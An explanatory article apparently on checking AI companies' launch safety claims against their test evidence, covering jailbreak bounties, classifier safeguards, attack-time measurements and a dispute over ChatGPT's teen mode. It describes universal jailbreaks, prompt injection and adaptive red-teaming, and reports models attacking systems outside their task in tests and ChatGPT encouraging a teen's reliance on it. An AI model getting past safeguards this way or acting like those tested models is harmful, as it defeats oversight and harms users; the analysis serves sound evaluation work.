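# Safety claims at AI model launches: how they outrun the evidence and how companies correct them

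## What companies claim about safety at launch, and what lies behind the claims

An AI model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. When a company releases a new model, it also makes statements about the model's safety, such as how often it refuses to help with a crime, what testers found when they attacked it, and which protections run while customers use it. A launch claim is a statement of this kind that the developer makes in or around the release announcement. Most of the evidence for launch claims is in a long report of safety tests and their results, which the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, call this report a system card. Google and xAI call theirs a model card.

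### What a release consists of

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with the usual launch video, scores on tests of ability, short safety summary and system card. The summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), has seven numbered points. In most of them OpenAI compares Astra favourably with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in one it admits that Astra's written-out reasoning has become less useful for catching misbehaviour. The same seven points open OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in nearly the same words, with an extra sentence about the limits of the alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend). The Next Web (2026) reported the day after the release that most of the attention had gone to the claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks.

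Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than 240 pages long, with a two-page summary near the front. Anthropic states in it that it ran most of the tests in-house. A changelog before the summary lists, with dates, what the company altered after publication. OpenAI's card for Astra had six changelog entries added in under four weeks, so anyone checking a claim needs to know which version of the card they read. Anthropic also publishes separate Risk Reports that cover all its models together, and uses the system card to explain how one new model changes the overall risk assessment.

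Google splits the material differently. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, publishes *Model cards*, which are "simple, structured overviews", and puts the full results in separate safety reports. The cards are not always released with the models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A spokesperson had told the magazine on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but it still had not appeared a week later.

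Companies supplement these documents with product pages, help pages and interviews with executives. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), for instance, is a site with plain-language summaries of a few results that the company selects from each card.

Different people write system cards and launch announcements. OpenAI advertised for an editor to take charge of its system cards, working with researchers, evaluators, red-teamers, policy experts, lawyers, communications staff and launch teams. Anthropic, in a job advertisement, called system cards one way it holds itself publicly accountable for its safety claims. Announcements have a different purpose. Anthropic sought someone for its communications team to shape the core messages of model launches, write blog posts and executives' talking points, and develop stories that "drive adoption of Claude". OpenAI has looked for a communications manager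 to present safety research in blogs, explainers, video and podcasts.

Researchers and policy staff read the card, while customers mostly see the announcement or a journalist's account of it. Several people may relay a test result before a customer hears of it, and the test conditions are the easiest part to leave out.

### Safeguards, and attacks on them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model or the model from causing harm. Companies use several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and many add a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A classifier can block a chemistry teacher's harmless question, just as a spam filter can block a real email from a bank. Both mistakes are called false positives.

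A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks work for one request or a few, but a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Prompt injection is a related attack on models that read email or web pages for their users. The attacker hides instructions in the email or page and hopes the model will follow them.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran its first live bounty for prompt injection, which lasted one week.

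Robustness is how well a safeguard holds up against people trying to defeat it. Some writers use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including attacks.

Even when companies report "robustness" in the narrow sense, they can have tested quite different things, depending on the attacker. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test with a stock of ready-made jailbreaks, each a single message, to see whether they made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. OpenAI tried ready-made attacks on Astra too, but it also used adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and change tactics in response to it. These attackers could read each answer and try something else, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

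### Five kinds of launch claim

Companies make five kinds of safety claims at launch, and each needs different evidence: a measured rate, a report that no problems were found, a comparison, a description of a safeguard in operation, and an overall verdict.

Even a measured rate, which looks like the plainest kind of safety claim, depends on how the company ran the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests. To get that percentage, Anthropic ran only 61 different requests 10 times each, for a total of 610 runs. To support a rate, a company needs the number of cases and failures, an account of who chose the cases and judged the answers, and a record of which safeguards were running. Companies differ in whether they test with safeguards on. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the model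 in ordinary use, while Anthropic kept safeguards on for its Opus 4.8 tests unless it stated otherwise.

A rate can vary greatly depending on what is counted. On one benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, an attacker using prompt injection had a 7.1% chance of beating Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts. In another test, with a different attacker, fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded. Both figures are correct, and a company could announce either. The 7.1% is also an average over very different tasks. The rate was 0.2% for coding and 24.4% for tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, so 24.4% is the relevant figure for a customer who wants the model for screen work.

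The strength of a claim that testing found no problems depends on how thorough the testing was. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that red teaming outside the company's strict policies "found no egregious concerns". That statement doesn't show how much testing there was or what would have counted as egregious. When a company gives numbers, readers can work out how much the result shows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test in which 520 harmful prompts produce no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate were 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174, the test would still find no failures about one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the company can claim only that the failure rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%.

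That calculation assumes 520 separate tries. By Kaur's reckoning, a skilled tester who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run only one trial. A new trial begins when that tester, or another, starts from scratch. A company that reports "none found" should also show that its testers can find the flaw in a model known to have it, because otherwise the result may reflect the testers' limits. OpenAI was careful not to overstate one such result. In a test that tempted models to attack systems outside their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI wrote that this did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

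Companies often make comparative safety claims at launch. OpenAI described the safeguards around its GPT-5.6 models as "our most robust yet", then called Astra its most robust frontier model to date. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, explains what such claims need. It gives a hypothetical example in which one jailbreak method succeeds 65% of the time and another succeeds 40% of the time. Saying that the first did better in this test is a description. Saying that it would do better in general is an inference, and calling it the superior method is an evaluation. The inference and the evaluation hold only if the two percentages estimate the same sort of thing and the test measures that thing properly. The paper draws a parallel with medicine, where nobody would accept a new drug as better because more patients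 survived two years on it than had survived three years on the old one.

To support a claim like "our safest model yet", a company must test the old and new models against the same attacks, with the same number of tries and the same judge. Even then, the choice of attacks can favor one model. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test for Astra from prompts that attacker programs had written to break earlier GPT models, and it warned that those models should therefore be expected to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training. This guards against rewarding a model that has only learned to resist its training attacks, but the test is still biased against the older models. Astra also did better against the adaptive attackers, which is stronger support for the claim. However, a comparison shows only that a model is safer than its predecessors, and it may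 still be easy to break.

A company that says a safeguard is in operation needs evidence that test scores can't supply. OpenAI announced that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra in which the model works with tools. To support that claim, a company needs engineering records showing where the monitor runs, for which customers and since when. To show that the monitor works, it would also have to measure how often the monitor catches misaligned behaviour. Companies often blur the difference between having a safeguard and having an effective one. Anthropic writes that it deploys certain models with automated filters "designed to detect and block" attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. That wording describes the filters' purpose and would be accurate even if they worked badly.

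The broadest claim a company makes at launch is an overall verdict on the model's safety. Anthropic concluded in its Opus 4.8 card that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations". It launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, as one it had "made safe for general use". No single test can support such a verdict. It requires a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The argument has to cover which dangers are in scope, how capable the model is of causing them, and how far the safeguards reduce them. Every step involves judgment, so a company can change its verdict without any new test of the model. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity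 testing had made the company less certain.

### Four ways a claim can stand to the facts

Suppose a company announces that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making poisons, and somebody later objects. The objection could mean any of four things.

The claim may have been false when it was made. For example, the filter could have blocked 1,820 of the testers' 2,000 requests, or 91%, and whoever wrote the announcement could have copied a different figure from the wrong row of the spreadsheet.

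A claim may also be true but unsupported when the company makes it. Suppose the testers did measure 99%, but on an old version of the filter. Engineers rebuilt it the week before launch, and nobody repeated the test until a month later, when the new filter blocked 99.2%. The company's claim was still an overstatement, which is a claim stronger than the evidence its maker held when making it, whether or not it later proves true.

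A third possibility is that the claim was true at launch but no longer is. The testers might have checked the final version properly and correctly found that the filter stopped 99% of attackers' requests. If attackers learn in the spring to disguise their requests as crossword clues, the filter might then stop only 80%, while the product page still lists 99%.

Last, the claim may be accurate in the system card, but the announcement may lead people to read it more broadly. In its system card, the company wrote that the filter blocks 99% of poison requests typed in English as a single message. The announcement gives the 99% figure without those conditions, under the headline "Safe for every classroom". A head teacher will reasonably assume that the figure also covers French, long conversations and perhaps bullying, so the announcement needs correcting even though the system card does not.

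These four cases reveal little about a company's honesty. A company can make a false claim without overstating its evidence, for example if its test software miscounted and the results looked excellent. The legal meaning of "misleading" may not match any of the four. One announcement can fit two cases at once if its headline is too broad and one of its figures has since gone out of date. Telling the cases apart mostly depends on knowing when the test ran, which version of the safeguard it covered, when the announcement went out, and what evidence the company had at that time.

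## Working out what the test results support

In February 2025 Anthropic published two tests of a new safeguard against universal jailbreaks, then invited the public to attack it for a week. The tests measured different things and did not all cover the same version of the safeguard, so each supports a different claim.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the results, describes two classifiers placed around Claude. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer while Claude is writing it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Anthropic trained both on examples it generated with Claude's help. The examples were based on a "constitution", a list of rules that allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but blocks recipes for mustard gas.

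### A bounty, an automated test and a public demo

Anthropic began with a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of the company's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

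In the technical paper, which has the same title as the post, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic was cautious in announcing a figure below that range, although the estimate relies on hours that participants reported themselves and may be too high.

The finding that nobody produced a universal jailbreak also depends on how the answers were graded. A language model compared each answer with those of a Claude model that had no safety training, and passed it if it scored at least half as well for detail. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report passed on more than five. The finding holds at both standards, but less clearly at the lower one, because the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the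 vast majority" of questions in a field, and seven out of ten is close to that.

The bigger limit is that people were attacking an early prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses that much will also block many attacks, and no company could sell it. Anthropic admitted in the post that the prototype refused too many harmless questions, but the 44% figure appears only in the paper.

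Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and refused far less often, and tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts instead of human testers. Of these prompts, 86% worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The new version refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations than Claude without the classifiers did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

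This version covered chemical weapons only. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method for the broader set of weapons in the bounty, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the 0.38% figure applies only to the narrower filter. They also set the classifiers' strictness to catch the most attacks in their own jailbreak collection, within limits on false positives. That tends to make a score slightly optimistic, but they had so few settings to choose that the effect is probably small.

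At the top of its post, Anthropic wrote that the updated version had achieved similar robustness "on synthetic evaluations", but further down it repeated the claim without that qualifier. The omission matters because the bounty hunters had never attacked the updated version. The earlier version had withstood 3,000 hours of human attack and the updated one was practical to run, but Anthropic's evidence did not yet show that either version was both practical and robust to human attack.

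The public demo, which ran from February 3 to 10, tested a later version than the prototype against human attackers. It had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's update of February 13, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the bug bounty company that helped run the challenge. All four results are evidence for a customer who wants to know whether people can get dangerous answers out of the system.

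Statements about an ongoing test go out of date quickly. On February 9 Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that someone had cleared every level but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found", as The Decoder (2025) reported. Four days later Anthropic announced that someone had found one.

Anthropic's later post about the successor system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, confuses where that jailbreak came from. Anthropic wrote there that it had run "a bug bounty program" in which one universal jailbreak was found, but the original page, with its dated changelog, shows that the jailbreak was found in the demo, after the bounty had produced none. The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic added cash prizes two days into the demo and posted the terms at HackerOne, which later called the $55,000 it paid out "bounty rewards". But anyone who reads only the later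 post will conclude that the prototype was jailbroken during the two-month bounty.

In May 2025 the company announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it was opening another bounty, on an updated version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the successor system, reports human testing of first-generation classifiers on the same model. Attackers in that testing found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question in at least half the full detail, after 27 hours on average. So the "one" in the later post can't refer to that round either.

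### What a result of "none" leaves open

A clean result puts a ceiling on how weak a system can be, and the ceiling is easy to work out. Suppose that every participant has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, and that nobody's result affects anybody else's. One person fails with probability 1 − p, so n people all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

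(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur's figure of 0.57% for a test of 520 prompts comes from it.

For 183 participants, the rule gives 3/183, or 1.6%, so the bounty result was compatible with a system that about one person in 61 could break. If 339 new people had attacked that system, each with the same 1.6% chance, five or six would have succeeded on average. The demo had fewer successes, one by the strict count and four by the loose one. It therefore would not have contradicted the bounty even if the prototype and the demo version had been the same filter, with the same questions. Similarly, if one person in 339 can break a system, there is a 58% chance that a group of 183 people will all fail.

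The same calculation applies to hours of testing if successes arrive at a steady average rate. No success in 1,000 hours is consistent with a rate as high as one every 333 hours. Twenty-five people can complete 1,000 hours of testing in one working week, though the figure sounds impressive in an announcement. At the upper bound, eight or nine full-time attackers could expect one success between them in that week. The bounty's 3,000 hours are consistent with up to one success every 1,000 hours, or three or four in a 3,700-hour demo.

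A company can make the bound look better by changing the unit. Anthropic's successor system went through 1,736 hours of attack and about 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The rule of three puts the success rate below one per 66,000 attempts, or one per 579 hours. These bounds are equivalent, since the testers made about 114 attempts an hour, but the first sounds far safer. Hours are the less misleading unit here, because at nearly two attempts a minute, few of the attempts can be separate tries in Kaur's sense.

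Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues counted what they call high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got at least half the full detail on more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and one in 198,000 to the new one. Anthropic correctly called the new rate the lowest it had measured. But at the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system may well be stronger, since it checks each answer together with the request that prompted it, but the count by itself is modest evidence for that.

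The choice of baseline affects the claim about false positives even more. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals of harmless questions, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. In the paper's comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop from that generation is about a third.

The rule of three also assumes that future attackers will be like the testers, an assumption that failed in one of Anthropic's own tests. The company tried a design that came between its old classifiers and their final successor. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that got answers to every question. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Further testing by the bounty participants, however extensive, would not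 have measured how likely those experts were to succeed.

A careful writer could have said of the 2025 bounty, "In two months, 183 invited testers found no single jailbreak that got our prototype to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic." The company could also have predicted that similar testers would succeed less than 1.6% of the time. The bounty did not provide enough evidence to call the prototype "resistant to universal jailbreaks."

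### When attackers can try again

A measured success rate has to be compounded over repeated attempts, because an attacker doesn't have to stop after one refusal. Suppose each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, as in Anthropic's automated test, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is then 0.956ᵏ. This first drops below half at 16 attempts, so an attacker who can try 16 times is more likely than not to get through. With 52 attempts, the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold an attacker with 100 attempts to a 50% chance, the filter would have to let through no more than about 0.7% of attempts.

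OpenAI's figures for its newer models can be read in the same way. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding by the second try against Sol and by the eighth against Astra. That is a real improvement, and OpenAI also runs classifiers on top of the model's own refusals. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how often someone would succeed after an afternoon of trying.

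Real attempts are not independent, though, so the 16 tries are only a guide. The 4.4% means that roughly 440 out of 10,000 prompts worked. Resending one of the others will probably fail again, but anyone who gets one of the 440, including from another attacker, will probably succeed on the first try. In the defender's favour, each success in that test answered only one question, and no single method in the collection got answers to all ten.

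Adaptive attackers also learn from each refusal, so their twentieth attempt can be much more likely to succeed than their first. In the demo, they also got feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic points out that a real criminal would get no such feedback, and that in real use the company could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix the gaps they find. It did not change the classifiers during the demo. These are fair reasons to think the demo was easier than a real attack. But a real attacker has no deadline, and may value the answers at more than the demo's top prize of $20,000.

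Assuming independence can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues modeled a weapons project with many steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. On this basis, they suggested that the classifiers could reduce the danger of long projects by several orders of magnitude. They called the model illustrative, and that caveat matters because the steps are not independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works on one question after another.

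### Known attacks and new ones

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to collect known attacks and run them all. This costs little and tests every model in the same way. But it overstates the strength of the defence, because developers have seen the published attacks and trained their systems against them, while attackers can use others. In the 2025 bounty, none of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks. The best participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading.

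Testing a new version with attacks collected from an earlier one has a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the bounty prompts on several systems. About 14% worked on Claude with its ordinary safety training alone, and 0.5% worked on the prototype with both classifiers. The improved classifiers did better still. But people had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and the researchers warned that the result might not show how the improved version would do against attackers who targeted it.

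The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI security research, combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 up to launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent.

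Both results can be right. The government testers adapted their attacks to the system and had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they had information about its workings that ordinary users don't. By the rule of three, FAR.AI's clean result means fewer than one in 500 attacks of the kind it tried would work on Sol. It sets no limit on other kinds, and FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The test is much better at exposing weak models than at confirming strong ones. A universal jailbreak for Grok cost about $58 to find, which is unacceptable regardless of what adaptive attackers can do.

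FAR.AI and Anthropic also defined "universal" differently. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, while Anthropic's testers in 2025 had to get all eight or all ten answers. A company that reports "no universal jailbreaks" should say how many requests an attack had to work on to count as universal.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 with adaptive attackers, as it later did with Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test gets harder to pass as the attacker gets more tries, because a single error by the model or the grading program counts as a failure. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive". It also reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort, and the government testers still found more jailbreaks.

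### How long expert attackers need

Skilled attackers usually get through in the end, so the time they need is a more useful measure than whether they succeed. AISI has the longest public record, and it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests in the first system, using an attack that was already public. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

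The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives a headline figure of a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". The figure compares the seven hours that the institute's experts took to break a recent system with the 10 minutes they took to break an earlier one. The evidence is one test on each system, on biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended subjects. It supports the claim that the recent system took about 40 times as long to break on that subject, but not that a generation of models improved 40-fold.

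In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, called attack time "a pretty rough metric". On one model, his team needed about five hours for biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A company that advertises the five hours without naming the subject is describing only its strongest defence. Times also varied among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies said that his team's attacks had grown more sophisticated each time the defences improved. Equal times a year apart may therefore mean that the defence has improved.

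More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defence. A launch claim that a model is safer because it is more capable therefore needs its own evidence.

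Expert testers were still getting past AI models' safeguards in 2026. AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini, according to a New York Times report from May, which The Indian Express published as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In February, the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

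The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. The previous year's figure of seven hours was for biological weapons, so the two don't show a decline. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check how well the final setup held up because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six hours therefore apply to the safeguards before these updates.

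## Checking the announcement against the evidence

A sound test may still not support the claim a company makes about it. Readers can check by comparing the announcement with the test report in six steps.

1. Copy the exact sentence from the announcement, with its date. A news report won't do, because journalists sometimes strengthen a claim when they retell it.
2. Find the test behind the sentence. If the company links to none, search the system card for the same number or subject. Some sentences have no test behind them, because they only describe what a safeguard is for.
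3. Write down what the testers had in front of them: the version of the model, its settings, and which safeguards were running.
4. Find the comparison. A word like "stronger" needs an older system that went through the same test.
5. List the limits that the company itself states in the report, often in the paragraph above a table or in a footnote.
6. Go back to the announcement and see which of those limits are still there.

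An announcement can't include every caveat, so leaving one out is not automatically a fault. The omission matters if a reader who knew about the caveat would act differently. By that standard, it mattered that Anthropic dropped the qualifier "on synthetic evaluations" from its claim about Constitutional Classifiers.

Some entries will stay blank. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how evaluators report their work, found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. It is better to leave an entry blank than to fill it with what seems most likely.

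### "Stronger" protections for teenagers

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a mode of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), promised "stronger built-in safety protections". Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT, about half of them before the launch. On October 7, it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), describes the tests in enough detail to check both OpenAI's promise and the nonprofit's rating.

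The only safety scores OpenAI pointed to in the announcement were from new under-18 tests in its system cards, which it had published twelve days earlier in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). On eating disorders, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 out of 1, against 0.635 for the latest version of the model it replaced. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, it scored 0.865 against 0.725. OpenAI called this second result a gain, then reported in the next sentence that it had seen no statistically significant differences. It doesn't give the number of cases with the scores. If each score is simply the share of separate cases a model passed, a difference as large as the one on eating disorders would normally be significant with about 50 cases per model. So the test may be very small, or its cases may not be independent.

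Step 3 has a bigger problem, because OpenAI ran these tests on the model without its system-level safeguards. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features around the model, so the scores can't show that the new mode protects teenagers better than the old arrangement did. OpenAI also warned in the card that the cases were deliberately hard and didn't represent typical use. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, not specific to teenagers, Sol's share of acceptable answers had fallen from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop, though OpenAI said it saw no such worsening in live experiments. OpenAI mentioned only one of these points in the announcement, where it described the cases as "challenging".

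Common Sense Media made the missing comparison by running the same prompts before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had marked 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts as calling for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and 23% after. The share of answers that offered any resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical service) fell from 77% to 74%. The share that told the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. With 201 prompts, the drop in hotline mentions is larger than chance would usually produce, but the drop in answers offering any resource is not.

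The share of answers that mentioned a hotline also fell from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

The nonprofit wrote in its summary that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode". It acknowledged in its limitations section that any change in the underlying model would be mixed up with the effect of the new mode, but left this out of the summary, just as companies leave limits out of their headline claims. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on August 6, in the middle of the first round of testing. The results are therefore good evidence of what the test accounts got in September, but much weaker evidence that teen mode was the cause.

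### The argument over parental alerts

OpenAI mainly disputes what the report says about alerts. It had announced that parents with linked accounts would receive safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations", but gave no figures for how often or how quickly. On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked for both figures on behalf of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

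The institute then set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. Its testers posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations were explicit from the start and lasted from under five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI's head of youth and families had told reporters at the launch that employees review flagged content first and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour.

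OpenAI replied that alerts only start to work about three hours after a parent links the accounts. It told Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" too early, "making their findings inaccurate". The nonprofit checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, told KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the accounts linked for more than three hours had produced no alerts either.

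OpenAI is right that the newest accounts can't show whether a working alert system would have caught the crisis. But they do show that a parent who links accounts on the evening of a crisis gets no alerts that evening, which the announcement didn't mention. OpenAI has since added the delay to its help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, and warned there that alerts are not real-time monitoring.

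The older accounts are evidence, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many there were, and the conclusion depends on the number. If there were two, and their results were independent, getting no alerts from either would be compatible with a system that alerts parents in up to 78% of such cases. With six such accounts and no alerts, the maximum falls to 39%, which would be a poor record for a feature of this kind.

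I would not rely on the nonprofit's explanation for the pattern, which is that alerts depend on weeks of worrying history rather than on how serious a message is.

The four accounts that produced alerts had been in use for longer, so the three-hour delay could explain much of the same pattern. One of the four alerts dates from August 28, only three days after the second round of testing began.

OpenAI's reply also overreaches, because a delay in activating alerts has no bearing on what ChatGPT told teenagers about hotlines or homework. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reported that, according to the institute, OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's own finding that alerts about eating disorders went live on September 10, more than two weeks into its second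 round of tests. On conflicts of interest, Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute's funders include both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

### Sentences that are hard to prove false

Several other sentences in the announcement hold up when read literally. OpenAI wrote that under its rules for teenagers ChatGPT "should not" encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI was describing a rule and made no claim about how often the model follows it. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), restated this as a promise that the chatbot "is prevented" from suggesting such things.

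In the tests, ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. But when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the new rules. Arab News reported that at least eight states have sued OpenAI, partly over what it told the public about safety testing, so the difference between setting a rule and the model following it may come up in court.

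OpenAI also announced homework reminders that "can recognize" a teenager taking a shortcut and redirect them to Study Mode, which tutors instead of giving answers. ChatGPT usually recognized the shortcut, showing a reminder in 91% of runs, but it still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% before the launch.

OpenAI says its system automatically places users in teen mode if it estimates that they are under 18. Testers using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged that age in its answers but never switched the accounts to teen mode. OpenAI's statement would be true even if the system hardly ever estimated that a user was under 18, so parents need to know how often it does.

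### Results and a verdict, with nothing in between

Dangerous-capability tests measure, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It is often unclear how the results support the company's conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe.

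One of Stein-Perlman's examples was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI reported four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the rest, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this conclusion, but it didn't include them in the report. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models because they didn't try hard enough to draw out the models' abilities in testing, and that outsiders couldn't tell how large the underestimate was.

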